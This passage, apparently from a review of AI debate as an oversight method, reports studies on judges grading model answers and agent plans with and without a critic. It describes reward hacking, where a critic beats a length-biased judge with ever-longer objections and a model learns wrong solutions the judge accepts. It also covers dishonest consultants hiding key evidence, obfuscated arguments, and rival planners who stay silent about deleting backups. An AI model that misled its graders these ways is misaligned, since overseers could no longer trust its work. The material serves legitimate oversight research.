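Debate also raised accuracy among judges who already had opinions, by 7 points in both the mainstream and the sceptical group. Its advantage over consultancy was clear only among mainstream judges, because the sceptics also improved somewhat with a consultant.

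### Stronger models in 2026

Two studies from 2026 test debate without a text hidden from the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Human judges improved from 41% to 58% after a debate, while those who talked to a consultant went from 51% to 49%. The debate group started ten points lower, so some of its gain may be a return towards chance.

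AI judges answered most questions correctly before reading any debate. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. Two Gemini models and GPT-4o showed no clear change. A debate can add little for a judge that starts at 85% or 90%, and it always exposes the judge to a well-made argument for a wrong answer.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a format closer to plan approval. A model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argues for it. A critic, the same model with different instructions, may agree or disagree. The judge sees the problem, the solution and both arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison without a critic, the proposer still defends its own solution, so it doesn't have to argue for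 an answer it would reject.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | −0.2 |

Macro-F1 averages the judge's F1 on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that accepts every solution scores badly. In the first three rows, false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 points and false rejections hardly changed. The gain in the third row was smaller, at 7.3 points, when the judge had simpler instructions.

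The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what it said. Neither condition held in the last two rows. Adding a second author can lead a small grader to stop checking the solution itself. When gpt-oss 20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the solution 67% to 82% of the time. When it reached one with a critic, it had done so 16% to 31% of the time and tended to summarise the two sides instead.

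Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Adding rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the three successful pairings, so an operator could ask for one critique and skip the rebuttals.

### Why an opponent reveals what the planner omits

Under the scoring rule of Michael and colleagues, the two advocates have opposite interests in every fact that would change the judge's mind. Suppose the judge gives answer A probability p, and a missing quotation would change this to p′. Revealing the quotation changes the two scores by

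A's advocate: log₂(p′ / p)

B's advocate: log₂((1 − p′) / (1 − p))

One of these is positive and the other negative whenever p′ differs from p. If the quotation lowers A's probability from 0.7 to 0.2, A's advocate loses 1.8 points and B's advocate gains 1.4. B's advocate will therefore reveal the quotation if he has found it, can prove it and has room for it. A summariser with no stake has no reason to hide the quotation, but also gains nothing by looking for it.

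The judges' mistakes fit this account. Michael and colleagues found that in 13 of the 25 consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent would have had every reason to quote it. In debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the most common problem was that the honest advocate failed to use important evidence (11 of 24 errors). With an opponent present, whether key evidence was left out depended on the opponent's skill, and such omissions were less common (11 cases in 154 debates, compared with 13 in 96 consultancies).

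A judge can also learn more from silence when there is an opponent. A planner's silence is unreliable evidence because the planner may have nothing to report or may be lying, but an opponent who leaves a claim unchallenged has passed up a chance to win. This may be why debaters needed fewer quotations than consultants. However, an opponent's silence is informative only if the opponent had time to reply, and in 6 of the 24 debate errors, the judge had stopped after the opening statements.

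#### When both advocates gain from silence

The argument above fails for a fact that favours neither answer. Some of the questions about the stories rested on a false premise or had a wrong official answer. An advocate who pointed this out would not have moved any probability from the other side to his own, so the rules gave neither side a reason to do it. Such questions account for 3 of the 24 debate errors and 1 of the 25 consultancy errors, too few to show that anyone kept quiet on purpose.

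The same thing could happen with plans. Suppose two planners propose different ways to free space on the full server, and both plans delete the weekly backups. Neither planner gains by mentioning the backups if the grader only has to pick the better plan, and each has good reason not to mention them if the grader may also reject both. The operator can avoid this by having the second author argue against the plan instead of for a rival plan.

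Cooperation between the authors could bring the problem back. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two strong models try to resolve their disagreement instead of winning, and weak judges were more accurate with this method than with debate in 10 of 12 conditions. The method is therefore worth trying when both models aim for the right answer, but two planners that both aim for approval would have no disagreement about the backups to resolve.

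A critic that is rewarded when the grader rejects a plan can also mislead the grader. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions, with a weaker model as judge. If the judge gave the solution a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. The judge favoured long text, so in early runs the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won on almost every problem. A plan grader with the same bias would reject nearly every plan that such a critic argued against.

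Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle flaw.

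#### When the judge can't follow the missing point

Pointing out a decisive fact doesn't help an opponent if the judge doesn't see why it matters. In that case, p′ equals p in the formulas above. Kenton and colleagues (2024) examined 12 debates on logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. Each puzzle gave a set of rules, and the wrong answer contained reasoning with some statements reversed. The judge made a logical error in 11 of the 12 debates, even though the losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw to it.

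In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a harder version of the problem, which came up in debates about physics. A dishonest debater can build a long argument from many small steps, which they called an obfuscated argument. Both sides know that the conclusion is false, but neither can say which step contains the mistake, so the honest debater has nothing specific to show the judge. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates about short stories, but questions about a short story rarely need a long chain of reasoning, and judging a plan with forty dependent steps could.

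One response is to let the judge remain uncertain. Michael and colleagues suggest that, in the worst case, a judge could decide for a side only if that side has positively proved its point. For a plan, the judge would withhold approval until the planner has shown that the disputed step is safe. This rule would block some good plans, and it would not have helped the logic judge, which made mistakes without noticing that it was confused.

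### From stories to plans

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge in a consultancy. An AI grader that reads only a planner's summary is in the same position. The reading experiments give reason to expect that a skilled planner will often get a bad plan approved, and that an informed opponent will expose some of what the planner left out.

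Checked quotations can also be used in grading plans, at least for facts about the present. If the planner says that an off-site copy of the backups exists, a critic can quote a file listing that doesn't contain one, and a program can confirm that the listing came from the storage system. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a check, an advocate could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right.

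Unlike the answer to a question about a story, the effects of a plan that nobody has carried out can't be found in any existing document. Khan and colleagues expect other subjects to need other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics. For a plan, that evidence would be the results of a simulation or a small trial.

An opposing critic also needs the files, the logs and the user's request, along with the planner's summary, to be as well informed as debaters who had read the whole story. Even skilled debaters missed important passages in a story of 28,000 characters, and a long agent run contains far more text.

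Short plans need a different arrangement because the grader can read the commands itself. The experiments of Elasky and colleagues are more relevant here than the reading tests, since their judges saw the whole solution and a critic still helped in three of five pairings. Elasky and colleagues hope to use critics for long-term planning, but have tested them only on tasks where a program can determine the right answer. Before relying on a critic, an operator could run the same test on past plans with known outcomes, measuring whether the critic recognises the bad ones better than the grader does alone.
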